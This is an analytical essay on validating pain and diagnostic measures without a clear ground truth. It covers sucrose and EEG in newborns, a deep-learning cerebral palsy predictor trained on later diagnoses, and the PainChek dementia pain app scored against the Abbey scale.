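The choice of label matters most when someone uses the label to decide whether a treatment works. Nurses often give newborns a few drops of sucrose solution before a needle, and dozens of trials have found that it lowers their pain scores. In a trial published in *The Lancet* in 2010, Slater and colleagues measured the babies' brain activity as well as their pain scores.

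They randomly assigned 59 newborns at University College Hospital in London to half a millilitre of either 24% sucrose or sterile water, two minutes before a heel prick that the baby needed. The staff, researchers and parents did not know which baby had received which. The main outcome was a wave in the EEG that appears over the top of the head about half a second after the prick. The researchers compared it with the response to a harmless control touch and analysed only the part specific to the prick. They could do this for 44 of the babies:

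| | Sucrose (20 babies) | Water (24 babies) |
|---|---|---|
| Average PIPP score (95% interval) | 5.8 (3.7 to 7.8) | 8.5 (7.3 to 9.8) |
| Babies whose expression did not change | 7 | 0 |
| Average pain-specific brain activity (95% interval) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |

Sucrose lowered the PIPP score (p = 0.02), but the brain response was slightly, though not significantly, larger (p = 0.46). The reflex that pulls the leg away did not differ significantly either. Slater and colleagues concluded that sucrose might not be an effective painkiller and that doctors should not take the lower scores as evidence of pain relief.

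The result for brain activity is less certain than the result for behaviour. A rough calculation from the published averages gives a range of possible effects, from sucrose halving the brain response to doubling it. Later researchers treated a 40% fall as meaningful because adults whose brain response falls by a similar amount report clearly less pain. In *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials*, Cobo, Hartley and colleagues (2021) calculate that reliably detecting such a fall requires 132 babies, three times as many as Slater and colleagues analysed.

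Other studies have had mixed results. *Can Event-Related Potentials Evoked by Heel Lance Assess Pain Processing in Neonates?*, a systematic review, describes a 2008 trial with 72 newborns in which glucose also lowered PIPP scores without changing brain activity. That trial tested glucose with a pinprick that did not break the skin. But Gursul and colleagues cite an EEG study in which sucrose reduced a response at the front of the brain, and a study using light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, in which glucose weakened or blocked the response to a heel prick. They give these two studies less weight because the measurements were less specific to pain. That is a fair point, though Slater, one of the three authors, also led the 2010 trial.

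### Pain relief or only calm?

If sucrose works by calming babies, a lower pain score could hide pain that needs treatment. The Oxford Uehiro post compares this to suxamethonium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. A patient given only suxamethonium would not flinch from a scalpel but would still feel the pain. A face-reading model would rate that patient as comfortable, as would a nurse who scored only movement. Moultrie, Slater and Hartley (2017) argue in *Improving the treatment of infant pain* that painkillers work by changing the pain signals that reach the brain, and sucrose doesn't seem to change them.

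Evidence from older children also suggests that sucrose may not relieve pain. *Sucrose is not a pain medication*, a post on the medical blog First10EM, cites a review that found no pain relief from sucrose in toddlers or school-aged children, some of whom can say how much something hurts. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a newborn scale or an EEG, but newborns may respond to sugar differently.

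Supporters of sucrose can reply that the brain measure may not reflect what a baby feels. According to the Oxford Uehiro post, an editorial published with the trial objected that the researchers had measured too small an area of the brain, for too short a time, in too few babies. The brain wave ends within a second, whereas PIPP scores cover roughly the next 30 seconds. Sucrose could leave that first response unchanged and still make the period afterwards less unpleasant. Jones and colleagues, who use the same kind of EEG response, say nobody knows whether its size reflects how much pain a baby feels.

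Brain response and PIPP score are only loosely related even without sucrose. Their correlation was 0.36 across the babies Jones and colleagues studied. The correlation between brain response and facial expression was 0.60 among the 14 babies with lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and 0.14 among the 14 with higher levels. Jones and colleagues conclude that stress disrupts the link, so a stressed baby may have a strong brain response without showing it on its face. That would be worrying in intensive care, where many babies are stressed. But with groups this small, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

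*Sugaring the Pill* (2012) suggests that sucrose may be a "compensating pleasure", which leaves the pain unchanged but gives the baby something pleasant at the same time. This would fit both results in the 2010 trial. Sucrose would then be worth giving to a baby who has to have a needle, but it would be a poor reason to withhold a real painkiller.

Many clinicians consider it settled that sucrose relieves pain in newborns. *Analgesic effects of sweet-tasting solutions for infants* concludes that there is no longer genuine doubt about its effect during single procedures in healthy newborns. EMJ's *Sugar Relieves Pain in Newborns During Venepuncture* reports on a 2026 review of 29 trials with more than 2,700 babies. Mariana Bueno, one of the review's authors, calls sucrose "a simple, fast, and effective way to reduce that pain".

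The number of trials makes it very likely that sucrose changes behaviour, but it can't show that the scales measure pain. If a baby in pain scores as comfortable because it is calm, every trial that relies on the scales repeats the error. The average effect is also modest. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of reviews, reports a reduction of 1.74 PIPP points 30 seconds after a heel prick, while Hartley and colleagues defined a clinically significant fall on the revised scale as 2 points.

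The Oxford Uehiro post argues for continuing to give sucrose. There is good evidence that repeated pain harms newborns, whereas harm from sucrose was still speculative in 2010. Gursul and colleagues have since pointed to studies in which repeated doses altered brain structure in animals and behavioural development in infants, and call for research on long-term effects.

### Testing the brain measure with a local anaesthetic

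A treatment known to block pain signals offers a way to check the EEG measure. For such tests, Slater's group in Oxford developed a standard waveform from the brain responses of full-term babies. Software stretches or shrinks this waveform to fit each new recording:

$$\text{EEG}(t)=\beta\,w(t)+\text{error}$$

Here $w(t)$ is the standard waveform, and $\beta$ is the factor by which the software scales it to match the baby's EEG between about 0.4 and 0.7 seconds after the prick. A $\beta$ of 0 means no sign of the response, and 0.5 means a response half the size of the standard one. People still decide which recordings are too noisy to use, but they don't have to judge how strong the response is.

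Moultrie and colleagues report that the method worked in four separate groups of babies, and that tetracaine, a skin anaesthetic, significantly reduced the response. Sounds, flashes of light and harmless touches do not produce the same wave, even when they arouse the baby about as much. This is good evidence that the measure detects pain signals from the skin and not just startle. However, the anaesthetic test used a mild experimental stimulus, and Gursul and colleagues note that a heel prick is deeper and stronger.

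The anaesthetic test also can't settle whether sucrose relieves pain. A local anaesthetic stops the signal before it reaches the brain, so it should reduce both the EEG response and any pain the baby feels. Sucrose might change how the baby experiences a signal that has already reached the brain. A measure of the incoming signal could pass the anaesthetic test and still fail to detect that kind of relief.

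Baxter and colleagues are planning a larger check that pools EEG recordings from many research centres. They will compare heel pricks with sham pricks, and painful procedures done with and without a general anaesthetic or a deep nerve block. A general anaesthetic changes much of the brain's activity, so a smaller response under it would be weak evidence that the EEG measure is specific to pain. They leave skin anaesthetics out of the main test because these may not penetrate deeply enough. They also won't require the EEG to agree with PIPP-R, since neither is a gold standard. Independent data are badly needed because only one research centre currently uses this exact method.

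### Morphine, paracetamol and touch

Hartley and colleagues used PIPP-R and the EEG measure as joint main outcomes in their trial of oral morphine. Premature babies received morphine or a placebo an hour before a medically necessary heel prick and eye examination. The researchers planned to include 156 babies but stopped after randomising 31 because morphine was affecting the babies' breathing. Three of the 15 babies given morphine needed resuscitation with breathing support, compared with none of the 15 given the placebo.

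| | Morphine | Placebo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPP-R after the eye examination | 11.1 | 10.5 | 0.5 (−2.0 to 3.0) |
| Brain response to the heel prick | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.25 (−0.16 to 0.80) |

Neither measure improved. Hartley and colleagues say that the trial was too small to show whether morphine relieves pain, although the interval excludes a 40% fall in the brain response, which would have been about 0.30. The agreement between the two measures does not validate either, because morphine may not have relieved the pain at this dose, or it may have brought relief that neither measure could detect.

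Results for touch have been inconsistent. Cobo and colleagues found that babies whose legs were gently brushed for ten seconds before a heel prick had a 39% smaller brain response than babies who were not brushed. The comparison included only 31 babies, and the difference was clearly significant only after the researchers allowed for how strongly each baby had reacted to a mild poke beforehand. They also found some evidence that paracetamol reduced the brain response to a vaccination, but this came from an observational study and they call for a randomised trial.

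Hauck and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 112 newborns, in which parents did the stroking. The brain response was 0.11 lower in the babies stroked before the prick (95% interval 0.42 lower to 0.20 higher), while their PIPP-R scores were 1.1 points higher (0.42 lower to 2.61 higher). Neither difference was statistically significant. Parents may not stroke as evenly as a trained researcher with a brush, or the earlier effect may have been partly due to chance.

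*The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures* describes a trial that compares sucrose with holding a premature baby against its mother's bare skin. The researchers expect skin contact to produce a smaller brain response to the prick than sucrose does, and a smaller gap between brain activity and behaviour. To find out whether sucrose reduces the brain response at all, researchers would need a group of babies given water, with enough babies to detect a moderate effect.

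## Infant movements and cerebral palsy: waiting for the outcome

Doctors can later find out whether an infant has cerebral palsy, but not how much a heel prick hurt a newborn. Cerebral palsy is a lasting impairment of movement and posture caused by early brain damage or abnormal brain development. Doctors usually diagnose it between 12 and 24 months, and milder forms later, because slow motor development in a young infant has many possible causes. Therapy may work best before then, while the brain is still highly adaptable. A developer can film infants at about three months, wait a few years, and label each video with the child's eventual diagnosis.

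### What observers look for at three months

Trained observers can already pick out many of these infants with the General Movements Assessment (GMA), which the neurologist Heinz Prechtl and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Kirchheiner Brown (2025) describes the procedure in *eHealth applications and AI-solutions for early detection of cerebral palsy in newborns*. The infant lies on its back, awake and calm, while a camera records three to five minutes of movement without toys or talking. Until about nine weeks after the due date, healthy infants make slow, flowing, writhing movements. From then until about 20 weeks, they make "fidgety movements", which are small, irregular movements of the neck, trunk and limbs in all directions. These continue while the infant is alert and not reaching for anything.

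At three months, the observer mainly has to decide whether these movements are present. A healthy nervous system produces them unprompted, so their absence suggests that something has disrupted it. In the research Kirchheiner Brown summarises, abnormal or absent fidgety movements identified 97% of the infants who later had cerebral palsy, with a specificity of 89%.

Experienced observers usually agree. *Very low birth weight infants in China* cites a review in which 90 observers agreed 89% to 93% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.88. The two certified assessors in *Fidgety Movement Classification in Preterm Infants Without Major Structural Brain Abnormalities* had a kappa of 0.94. Agreement is far lower among vets watching lame horses, but these figures may not apply to every clinician who has taken the course. Maeda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Fidgety Movements Assessment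 Accuracy Survey in Japan*, asked 60 specialists to classify 20 clips as normal, abnormal or absent. The median score was 65% for the 18 certified assessors and 50% for the others. The survey probably contained more difficult clips than an ordinary clinic would see.

The choice of coefficient matters here too. Kirchheiner Brown reports an AC1 of 0.97 for home videos of very premature infants, of whom about 5% had atypical movements. If each observer called 5% of the infants atypical, that AC1 would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.71.

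### A model trained on the diagnosis

Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, used videos of 557 infants at high risk of brain injury from 13 hospitals in Norway, Belgium, India and the United States. Most were 11 to 13 weeks past their due date when filmed. Paediatricians later diagnosed cerebral palsy in 84 of the infants, at an average age of 3.4 years. The paediatricians did not know how observers had rated the videos.

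The program marks 19 points on the infant's body in every frame, which turns the video into a moving stick figure. It cuts the recording into five-second windows. Seventy versions of a neural network (ten designs, each trained seven times) estimate the risk in each window from the position and speed of the points and the lengths of the body segments. The median of the 70 estimates is the window's score, and the median across all the windows is the infant's score. The program predicts cerebral palsy if the infant's score is above a fixed threshold.

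The researchers trained the program on 418 infants and tested it on the other 139, of whom 21 had cerebral palsy. It found 15 of the 21, a sensitivity of 71.4%, and correctly cleared 111 of the other 118, a specificity of 94.1%. Two certified observers had rated the same videos, but the study left four infants with exaggerated fidgety movements out of their results. On the remaining 135 infants, the comparison looks like this:

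| | Cases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groos's model | 15 of 20 | 7 of 115 | 68% |
| Observers | 14 of 20 | 13 of 115 | 52% |
| An older program with hand-picked movement features | 15 of 20 | 32 of 115 | 32% |

The model raised about half as many false alarms as the observers, but the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The observers' sensitivity of 70% is well below the 97% in earlier research. Groos and colleagues suggest this is because they counted infants who fidgeted only sporadically as normal, contrary to the standard GMA course, and because they used one video per infant where some earlier studies used several.

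The sensitivities are similar because the researchers set both programs to match the observers. Each program found 15 of the 21 cases, the closest possible match to 70%, so the researchers may have chosen the thresholds using the test infants themselves. That would make the specificity look somewhat better than it would with thresholds chosen beforehand.

The model identified all eight children who later could not walk, but only seven of the twelve who could. It also identified only three of the seven whose cerebral palsy affected one side of the body. The infants it missed were mostly milder cases, which doctors also tend to diagnose late.

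### Right where the observers were wrong

The observers flagged 27 of the 135 infants, and 14 of those had cerebral palsy. A model that flagged all 20 infants with cerebral palsy and nobody else would have 100% sensitivity and specificity against the diagnosis. If Groos and colleagues had used the observers' ratings as the reference standard instead, that model would have had a sensitivity of only 52% (14 of 27) and a specificity of 94% (102 of 108). A model that copied the observers would have scored 100% on both while missing six children with cerebral palsy.

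A model trained on the diagnosis can also use movements that observers ignore. Kirchheiner Brown compared the risk scores from Groos's model, now called In-Motion, with two observers' judgements of whether the infant was fidgeting in five-second clips from 16 videos. The scores and judgements were only moderately related. Kirchheiner Brown concludes that the model seems to rely partly on other movements and might therefore complement the observers.

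But training on diagnoses does not stop a model from using irrelevant clues. The hospitals in the study treated different kinds of patients. According to the supplement by Groos (2022), the 37 infants in the Belgian study had all had a stroke around birth, and the 82 in the Indian study had all had disturbed brain function as newborns. If the hospitals also filmed differently, a model could learn to associate a camera angle with a level of risk. The 139 infants in the test were a random quarter of the same groups, so such a clue would have improved the test results too, although Groos and colleagues call the test an external validation. The stick figures remove backgrounds and lighting, which makes this less likely, but only a test at new hospitals could rule it out.

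### New infants, new hospitals and home videos

Other researchers have not been able to run that test. Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) note in *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* that Groos's complete model is not public, and that they asked research groups for trained models but did not get access. They could test one published model, which at first had an AUC of 0.86. However, the available code had allowed recordings of the same infant into both the training and test sets. When Segado and colleagues kept each infant's recordings in only one set, the AUC fell to 0.60.

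Segado and colleagues then built their own model from videos of 1,053 infants at a Philadelphia hospital. Before training, they set aside 186 infants, 19 of whom had no fidgety movements, and they published the final model and analysis plan before testing the model on this group. The AUC was 0.77. This is some of the most careful testing in the field, but the labels were clinicians' GMA ratings because the children's diagnoses were not yet available. They call this "not ideal", since it adds the observers' errors to the limits of the GMA itself.

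The number of false alarms also depended heavily on the threshold. With the threshold that worked best on the test infants, the model found 10 of the 19 positive cases and raised 16 false alarms among the other 167. With a threshold chosen on separate infants, it found 11 and raised 41 false alarms.

In *The 5000 Babies Project*, Alfano, Tinsley and colleagues (2026) did wait for the diagnosis. They filmed infants at 38 American clinics and checked their medical records at two and three years. Of 930 infants, 42 had cerebral palsy. The best type of model had a median AUC of 0.82, but the test was easier than screening would be. The researchers compared the 42 affected infants with infants who had no known diagnosis, and left out 231 with other conditions that can affect movement. Annotators also picked the 90 seconds of each video that best supported its label. They mainly looked for clear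 views of an active, calm infant, but if they knew the label, their choices could have revealed it to the model. Without the chosen clips, the best median AUC was 0.69. Both AUCs come from repeatedly dividing up the same 42 affected infants, without a separate final test.

Families far from a specialist could have their infants assessed from videos taken on their phones. In *Automated identification of abnormal infant movements from smart phone videos* (2024), Passmore, Kwong and colleagues trained a model on observers' ratings of home recordings. *Automatic Infant Movement Assessment Using Pose-LBP Features* reports that they had 503 videos of 341 infants and that the model detected 76% of those whose movements the observers had rated abnormal or absent. When Kirchheiner Brown wrote in 2025, nobody had validated Groos's model on home videos.

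In Kirchheiner Brown's study of 232 very premature infants in Denmark, 21% of families never sent a video. In *NeuroMotion smartphone application for remote General Movements Assessment*, a study in Kathmandu, 20 of 31 families sent videos, and only 16 children had one of adequate quality. If the families who don't send videos tend to be poorer or to have sicker children, a model's accuracy on the videos that arrive may not hold for those children.

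### What waiting costs

Groos's study enrolled infants from 2001 to 2018, and the results appeared in 2022. A developer who changes the camera or adds a new group of patients may have to wait years for new labels, whereas observers can rate a video in minutes. Waiting also yields few positive cases. The test included only 21 infants with cerebral palsy, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's sensitivity is wide, from 47.8% to 88.7%.

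Some children are also lost to follow-up before anyone knows their outcome. Groos and colleagues included only infants whose later status was known, and Alfano and colleagues excluded those without later medical records. Such exclusions distort accuracy estimates most when follow-up depends on the early test result, a problem known as verification bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 infants have cerebral palsy, and a test detects 70 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. Clinics follow up every flagged infant but lose half of the rest, including 15 of the 30 missed cases. The test then appears to detect 70 of 85 cases, so its apparent sensitivity rises from 70% to 82%. Its apparent specificity falls from 90% to 82% because half of the correctly cleared infants are also lost.

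Good record-keeping can prevent much of this. In Kirchheiner Brown's studies, parents who stopped taking part still allowed the researchers to use their child's diagnosis at age two.

An early warning can also change the outcome used to check it. Doctors may offer therapy to a flagged infant, and if a mildly affected child improves so much that nobody diagnoses cerebral palsy, a correct warning will look like a false alarm. Therapy cannot undo the brain injury, so this probably affects few children. A paediatrician who knows that an infant did not fidget may also look harder for cerebral palsy and diagnose a borderline case, making a false alarm look correct.

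Groos and colleagues largely avoided the second error by not showing the paediatricians the observers' ratings. Their model also could not have influenced most of the children's care, because they developed it after the last infant had joined the study. Alfano and colleagues took diagnoses from ordinary medical records, so some of the diagnosing doctors may have known the result of an earlier movement assessment. A model's accuracy will become harder to measure once hospitals start acting on its warnings.

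The later diagnosis can be wrong as well. Groos and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed several mild cases because some children's last examination was before the age of two. If the model had flagged any of these missed cases, the researchers would have counted a correct prediction as a false positive.

### From a high-risk clinic to every newborn

Only about half of infants with cerebral palsy have obvious risk factors at birth, according to Passmore and colleagues. A program with the sensitivity of Groos's model would therefore find about 36% of all cases if hospitals used it only on high-risk infants. That is a good argument for screening all newborns, but cerebral palsy is much rarer among them than among high-risk infants. Passmore and colleagues give a rate of 2.1 per 1,000 births, while Viseth (2026), in *Bruker KI for å avdekke cerebral parese hos babyer*, gives a rate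 of up to 8–10% for infants in intensive care because of extreme prematurity or other medical risks.

The table applies the model's sensitivity of 71.4% and specificity of 94.1% to 10,000 infants in each setting:

| Setting | Infants with cerebral palsy | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groos's test group (15.1%) | 1,511 | 1,079 | 504 | 68% |
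| High-risk intensive care (8%) | 800 | 571 | 546 | 51% |
| All newborns (0.21%) | 21 | 15 | 592 | 2.5% |

The program is equally accurate in every row, but if it screened all newborns, about 40 families would receive a warning for each child who had cerebral palsy. Healthy full-term infants may be easier to identify as unaffected than the infants in the study, so the true specificity could be higher. But it would have to be about 99.85% for half of the warnings to be correct, and a test on 118 unaffected infants cannot measure specificity that precisely.

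Lars Adde, who helped develop the model and was one of the study's two observers, told Viseth that hospitals might be able to use it in three or four years. He hopes it will free specialists' time, and it could do so as a first filter. If an observer as accurate as those in the study watched only the 607 flagged videos instead of all 10,000, and made errors unrelated to the model's, about 67 false alarms and 10 or 11 real cases would remain. Roughly one in seven of the remaining alarms would be right, but the two steps together would find only half of the affected infants. If the model and the observer tend to make the same mistakes, the second step would lose fewer real cases but also remove fewer false alarms.

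## Pain in people with dementia: a face-reading app scored against another scale

No later diagnosis will show how much pain a person with dementia was in. Most people with dementia could once say how much something hurt, and some still can, but the disease damages memory, language and comprehension as it advances. Someone may still feel a sore hip but be unable to understand a question about it, find the word for it or remember how it felt that morning. According to *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System* (Atee, Hoti and Hughes, 2018), up to 80% of people with dementia have pain, and it often goes unnoticed and untreated in those who can't describe it.

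Staff then use observation scales much like those for newborns. The Abbey Pain Scale gives 0 to 3 points for each of six signs, including sounds, facial expression and changes in behaviour, and a total of 3 or more out of 18 counts as pain. Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD) scores breathing, sounds, face, body language and how easily the person can be consoled, and a total of 2 or more out of 10 counts as pain. The Pain Assessment Checklist for Seniors with Limited Ability to Communicate (PACSLAC) is a list on which the observer ticks the behaviours they see.

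### What the phone scores and what the carer scores

PainChek, an Australian phone app, automates part of this work. An assessment takes about a minute:

1. The carer points the phone at the person's face for three seconds.
2. Software looks for nine small facial movements, such as a lowered brow, a wrinkled nose or closed eyes, and gives one point for each.
3. The carer answers yes or no to 33 other items, covering the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body.
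4. The app adds up the points. Out of a maximum of 42, a total of 6 or less counts as no pain. Pain is rated mild from 7 points, moderate from 12 and severe from 16.

The app uses AI only to score the face. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) describes 22,194 routine assessments from Australian dementia care. On average, the face contributed 1.16 points and the carers' answers 3.79, so the AI supplied less than a quarter of the average score. A carer's answers alone can put someone in the "severe pain" category, but the face score alone can't put them above "mild".

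The app scores facial movements that also occur without pain. Raised cheeks and pulled-up corners of the mouth each score a point, but both also occur in a smile. The software detected raised cheeks in 21% of the assessments that ended in "no pain", and closed eyes in 15%. The carers' items have similar problems. They include confusion, altered sleep and resisting care, which are common in dementia even without pain, and "painful medical conditions", which adds a point whether or not the condition hurts at the time.

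Automated scoring probably reduces observer bias in reading the face, as the app's makers say, but scores in the same 22,194 assessments still varied with who was using the app. After statistical adjustment, specialist dementia consultants gave an average of 12.5 points and nurses 9.9. Averages for individual homes and programmes ranged from 7.2 to 19.5, though the highest was very uncertain. Consultants may see residents in more pain, so the variation may not all be bias.

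Software may also read the faces of people with dementia less accurately than the faces it learned from, which are mostly those of younger, healthy adults. *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (Asgarian and colleagues, 2019) tested seven programs that locate points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. The programs did worse on older people with dementia than on older people without it, and the gap remained after retraining on various combinations of six datasets. The study did not test PainChek, but any program that uses such points to detect a grimace could miss one if the points are misplaced. Some of PainChek's validation studies also excluded people whose faces are the hardest to read. A British study excluded people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, and an American one excluded anyone who could not fully move their face.

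### Four studies against the Abbey scale

Researchers have mainly validated the app by having one person use it while another scores the same resident on the Abbey scale. The first two studies took place in Australian care homes. Babicova, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents*, made the same comparison in one British home. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the app in two London hospitals.

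| Study | People | Correlation with Abbey | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, first study | 40 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Australia, second study | 34 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| British care home | 22 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| London hospitals, at rest | 63 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| London hospitals, after movement | 63 | not measured | 0.42 |

The kappas are not strictly comparable. In the British home, kappa measured agreement between a researcher using the app and a nurse using the Abbey scale. In the hospitals, it measured agreement between two researchers who both used the app. The Australian kappas are weighted, so they count ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

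The 2018 note reporting the Australian results has three authors, all of whom owned shares in PainChek's maker. Two of them also co-authored the British care-home study. The hospital study lists no authors from the company, and its results are the weakest. The setting may explain this more than the absence of company authors does, because some items require having known the person for a week, and hospital staff may have known the patient for only two days. When Sampson and colleagues removed those items, agreement between the two researchers assessing patients at rest rose from 78% to 87%.

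The abstract reports inter-rater reliability as a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 at rest and 0.82 after movement, but the results table shows that these figures are correlations between total scores. Kappa for the pain categories was 0.15 at rest. This is partly because the app put 86% of ratings in the "no pain" category, and such an imbalance can make kappa low even when agreement is high (the kappa paradox). AC1, which is less sensitive to the imbalance, was 0.76. But the imbalance also makes the 78% agreement weak evidence that the researchers agreed on who was in pain.

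The three scales also gave very different pictures of the same patients at rest:

| Scale | Share rated as in pain at rest |
|---|---|
| PainChek | 14% |
| PAINAD | 40% |
| Abbey | 43% |

A hospital that switched from the Abbey scale to the app would find about a third as many patients in pain, even if the patients themselves had not changed. The correlation of 0.76 does not reveal this because it measures only whether the two scores rise and fall together. An app that always gave half the Abbey score would correlate perfectly with the scale and still miss many patients whose Abbey scores indicate mild pain.

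The app and the Abbey scale put patients in the same category 60% of the time, which Sampson and colleagues call substantial agreement. But so many patients were rated free of pain that chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, so by a rough calculation kappa was again only about 0.15. PainChek's developers had chosen the app's cut-offs to match Abbey categories in care-home residents, and those cut-offs don't seem to match as well in hospital patients.

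### What the regulators accepted

Australia registered the app in 2017 as a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class. In March 2025 the country's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, issued *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd*, which lets the company describe the app in advertisements as an observational tool that assists professionals and carers in assessing pain. Sampson and colleagues report that the app also has clearance in the UK.

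The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required more evidence. In October 2025 it put PainChek Adult in Class II, for devices of moderate risk. Its order (FDA, 2025) covers non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. The app is available only on prescription, and trained staff must interpret its score alongside other clinical information. For this type of device, the FDA requires tests of accuracy and of consistency on repeat assessments, "as compared to a relevant clinical reference standard".

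The main American study again used the Abbey scale as the reference standard. PainChek's support page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices* summarises the study, which covered 103 residents in five nursing homes. One rater used the app and another used the Abbey scale to assess each resident up to ten times, and neither saw the other's scores. The last column below shows how often the app gave the same category when someone repeated its assessment.

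| Category | Agreement with Abbey (95% interval) | Target | Met? | App's agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 92.6% (88.7–96.8) | Lower limit above 85% | Yes | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% (62.0–76.1) | Lower limit above 73% | No | 56% |
| Moderate | 75.0% (65.4–86.8) | Estimate above 73% | Yes | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% (66.7–100) | Estimate above 73% | Yes | 25% |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet because they left out the uncertainty in the estimate. If the study had applied the rule for mild pain to all three levels, the app would have failed on all three. The study had few cases of severe pain, and the company acknowledges that the app's ability to assess it is uncertain.

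The app agreed with the Abbey scale on severe pain 83% of the time but with itself only 25% of the time, which is odd. The small number of cases probably explains much of this, and residents' pain may also have changed between assessments. A conference abstract on the same study, *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* by Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), gives a predictive value of 38.3% for severe pain, so when the app reported severe pain, the Abbey rater usually did not. The app's total scores were somewhat more consistent than the Abbey scale's, with intraclass correlations of 0.73 and 0.59 respectively. Because the Abbey scale was the reference standard, its lower consistency limits how closely even a perfect app could have matched it.

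### Where pain enters the chain

Almost all of this evidence compares one observer's opinion with another's. The app's developers set its cut-offs to match the Abbey scale and then tested it against the same scale. The Abbey scale's developers had checked it against nurses' overall judgement of how much pain a resident was in. A systematic review, *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, found eight studies of the Abbey scale and judged the evidence for using it to be limited.

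Other pain scales are also validated partly against one another. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* describes PAINAD and PACSLAC as the best-tested pain scales for people with dementia in long-term care, and part of the evidence for each is that it correlates with the other.

A high correlation at one link guarantees surprisingly little about the far end. If the app's correlation with the Abbey scale is $r_1$, and the Abbey scale's correlation with real pain is $r_2$, then the app's correlation with real pain can lie anywhere in the range

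$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Suppose $r_1$ is 0.82, as in the British care home, and $r_2$ is 0.5, which is a guess because nobody can measure it. The app's correlation with pain could then be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.91, so the app could track pain far better than the Abbey scale does, or not at all. Neither extreme is likely, but the correlation of 0.82 doesn't rule them out.

Shared errors are more likely than these extremes. The app and the Abbey scale both score the face, voice, behaviour and body, so a resident who groans and pushes staff away out of fear rather than pain will score highly on both. In the London hospitals, the app's score at rest correlated about as strongly with a measure of general physical discomfort, including breathlessness (0.56, ignoring the sign), as with the pain scale PAINAD (0.53).

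A very large dataset doesn't help if both scores being compared come from the same checklist. Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026), in *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor*, analysed 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents. They built a "caregiver burden" score from 11 of the app's own items, including distress, crying and resisting care, and found that it rose with the pain score. This was almost certain to happen, because each of those items also adds a point to the pain score. A resident with seven of them would be classed as in pain even with no facial signs. Hoti and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap may inflate the association, but the paper's title still presents pain as the cause.

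Comparing scores before and after movement provides a slightly more independent check. Standing up should hurt someone with an arthritic hip, so a pain score ought to rise afterwards, and in the British home the app's average rose from 5.9 to 7.9. This is similar to inducing pain to test the app, but being moved can also frighten or annoy people. Researchers also disagree about what result to expect. The Australian studies counted it in the app's favour that its agreement with the other scale did not depend on whether the person had just moved, while the hospital study treated such a dependence as support for the app.

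### People who can still answer

The most direct way to test whether a pain scale detects pain is to ask people with milder dementia. Lukas and colleagues compared observers' ratings with what older people said about their own pain. According to a 2018 note by Atee and colleagues, observation scales improved recognition of whether someone was in pain by up to 25.4% above chance, and of how severe it was by up to 42.5%. If chance is 50%, observers correctly recognized whether someone was in pain at most about 75% of the time if the first figure means percentage points, or about 63% if it means a proportional improvement. Both are well below the 95% accuracy reported for the app, but the app was scored against the Abbey scale, not people's own reports of pain.

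PainChek's validation studies could have made more use of self-report. Carers are trained to ask a simple question first, such as whether the person has any pain, aching or soreness, and to use the app only if they can't get a reliable answer. Assessors in the early validation studies asked similar questions, yet the researchers judged the app by its agreement with the Abbey scale. In the London study by Sampson and colleagues, 24 of the 62 patients whose dementia was graded had a mild or very mild form. It seems unlikely that none of the 24 could have said whether something hurt, though Sampson and colleagues say that self-report was not possible in their population and that even mild dementia can make communication hard for someone who is ill, in a strange place and without their hearing aids.

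Their answers would have been imperfect, because people with dementia may forget pain that has just passed or agree with whatever the questioner suggests. Researchers could ask twice, a few minutes apart and in different words, and use only consistent answers.

A bigger problem is that the app may work for people who can talk but fail for those who can't. Some studies find that people with Alzheimer's disease show more pain behaviour than healthy people, so the same grimace might mean less pain. Frontotemporal dementia may make pain feel less unpleasant. Researchers could look for such changes by following people for years, comparing the app's scores with their own reports of pain while they can still give them, and checking whether the relationship changes as the dementia progresses.

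### Treating pain to see whether agitation falls

The other way to check for pain is to treat it, which works even for people who can no longer speak. If an agitated resident becomes calmer on a painkiller, pain was probably part of the problem. Husebo and colleagues (2011), in *Efficacy of treating pain to reduce behavioural disturbances*, tested this in a randomised trial with 352 residents of 18 Norwegian nursing homes. According to a later analysis of the trial, *The Interactive Relationship between Pain, Psychosis, and Agitation in People with Dementia*, residents had to have moderate to severe dementia and significant behavioural disturbance to take part, but they did not need a diagnosis of pain.

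The researchers randomised whole groups of residents to either usual care or individual stepwise treatment, which began with paracetamol and could move on to morphine, a buprenorphine patch or pregabalin. After eight weeks, agitation scores had fallen by an average of 17% in the treated groups, significantly more than with usual care.

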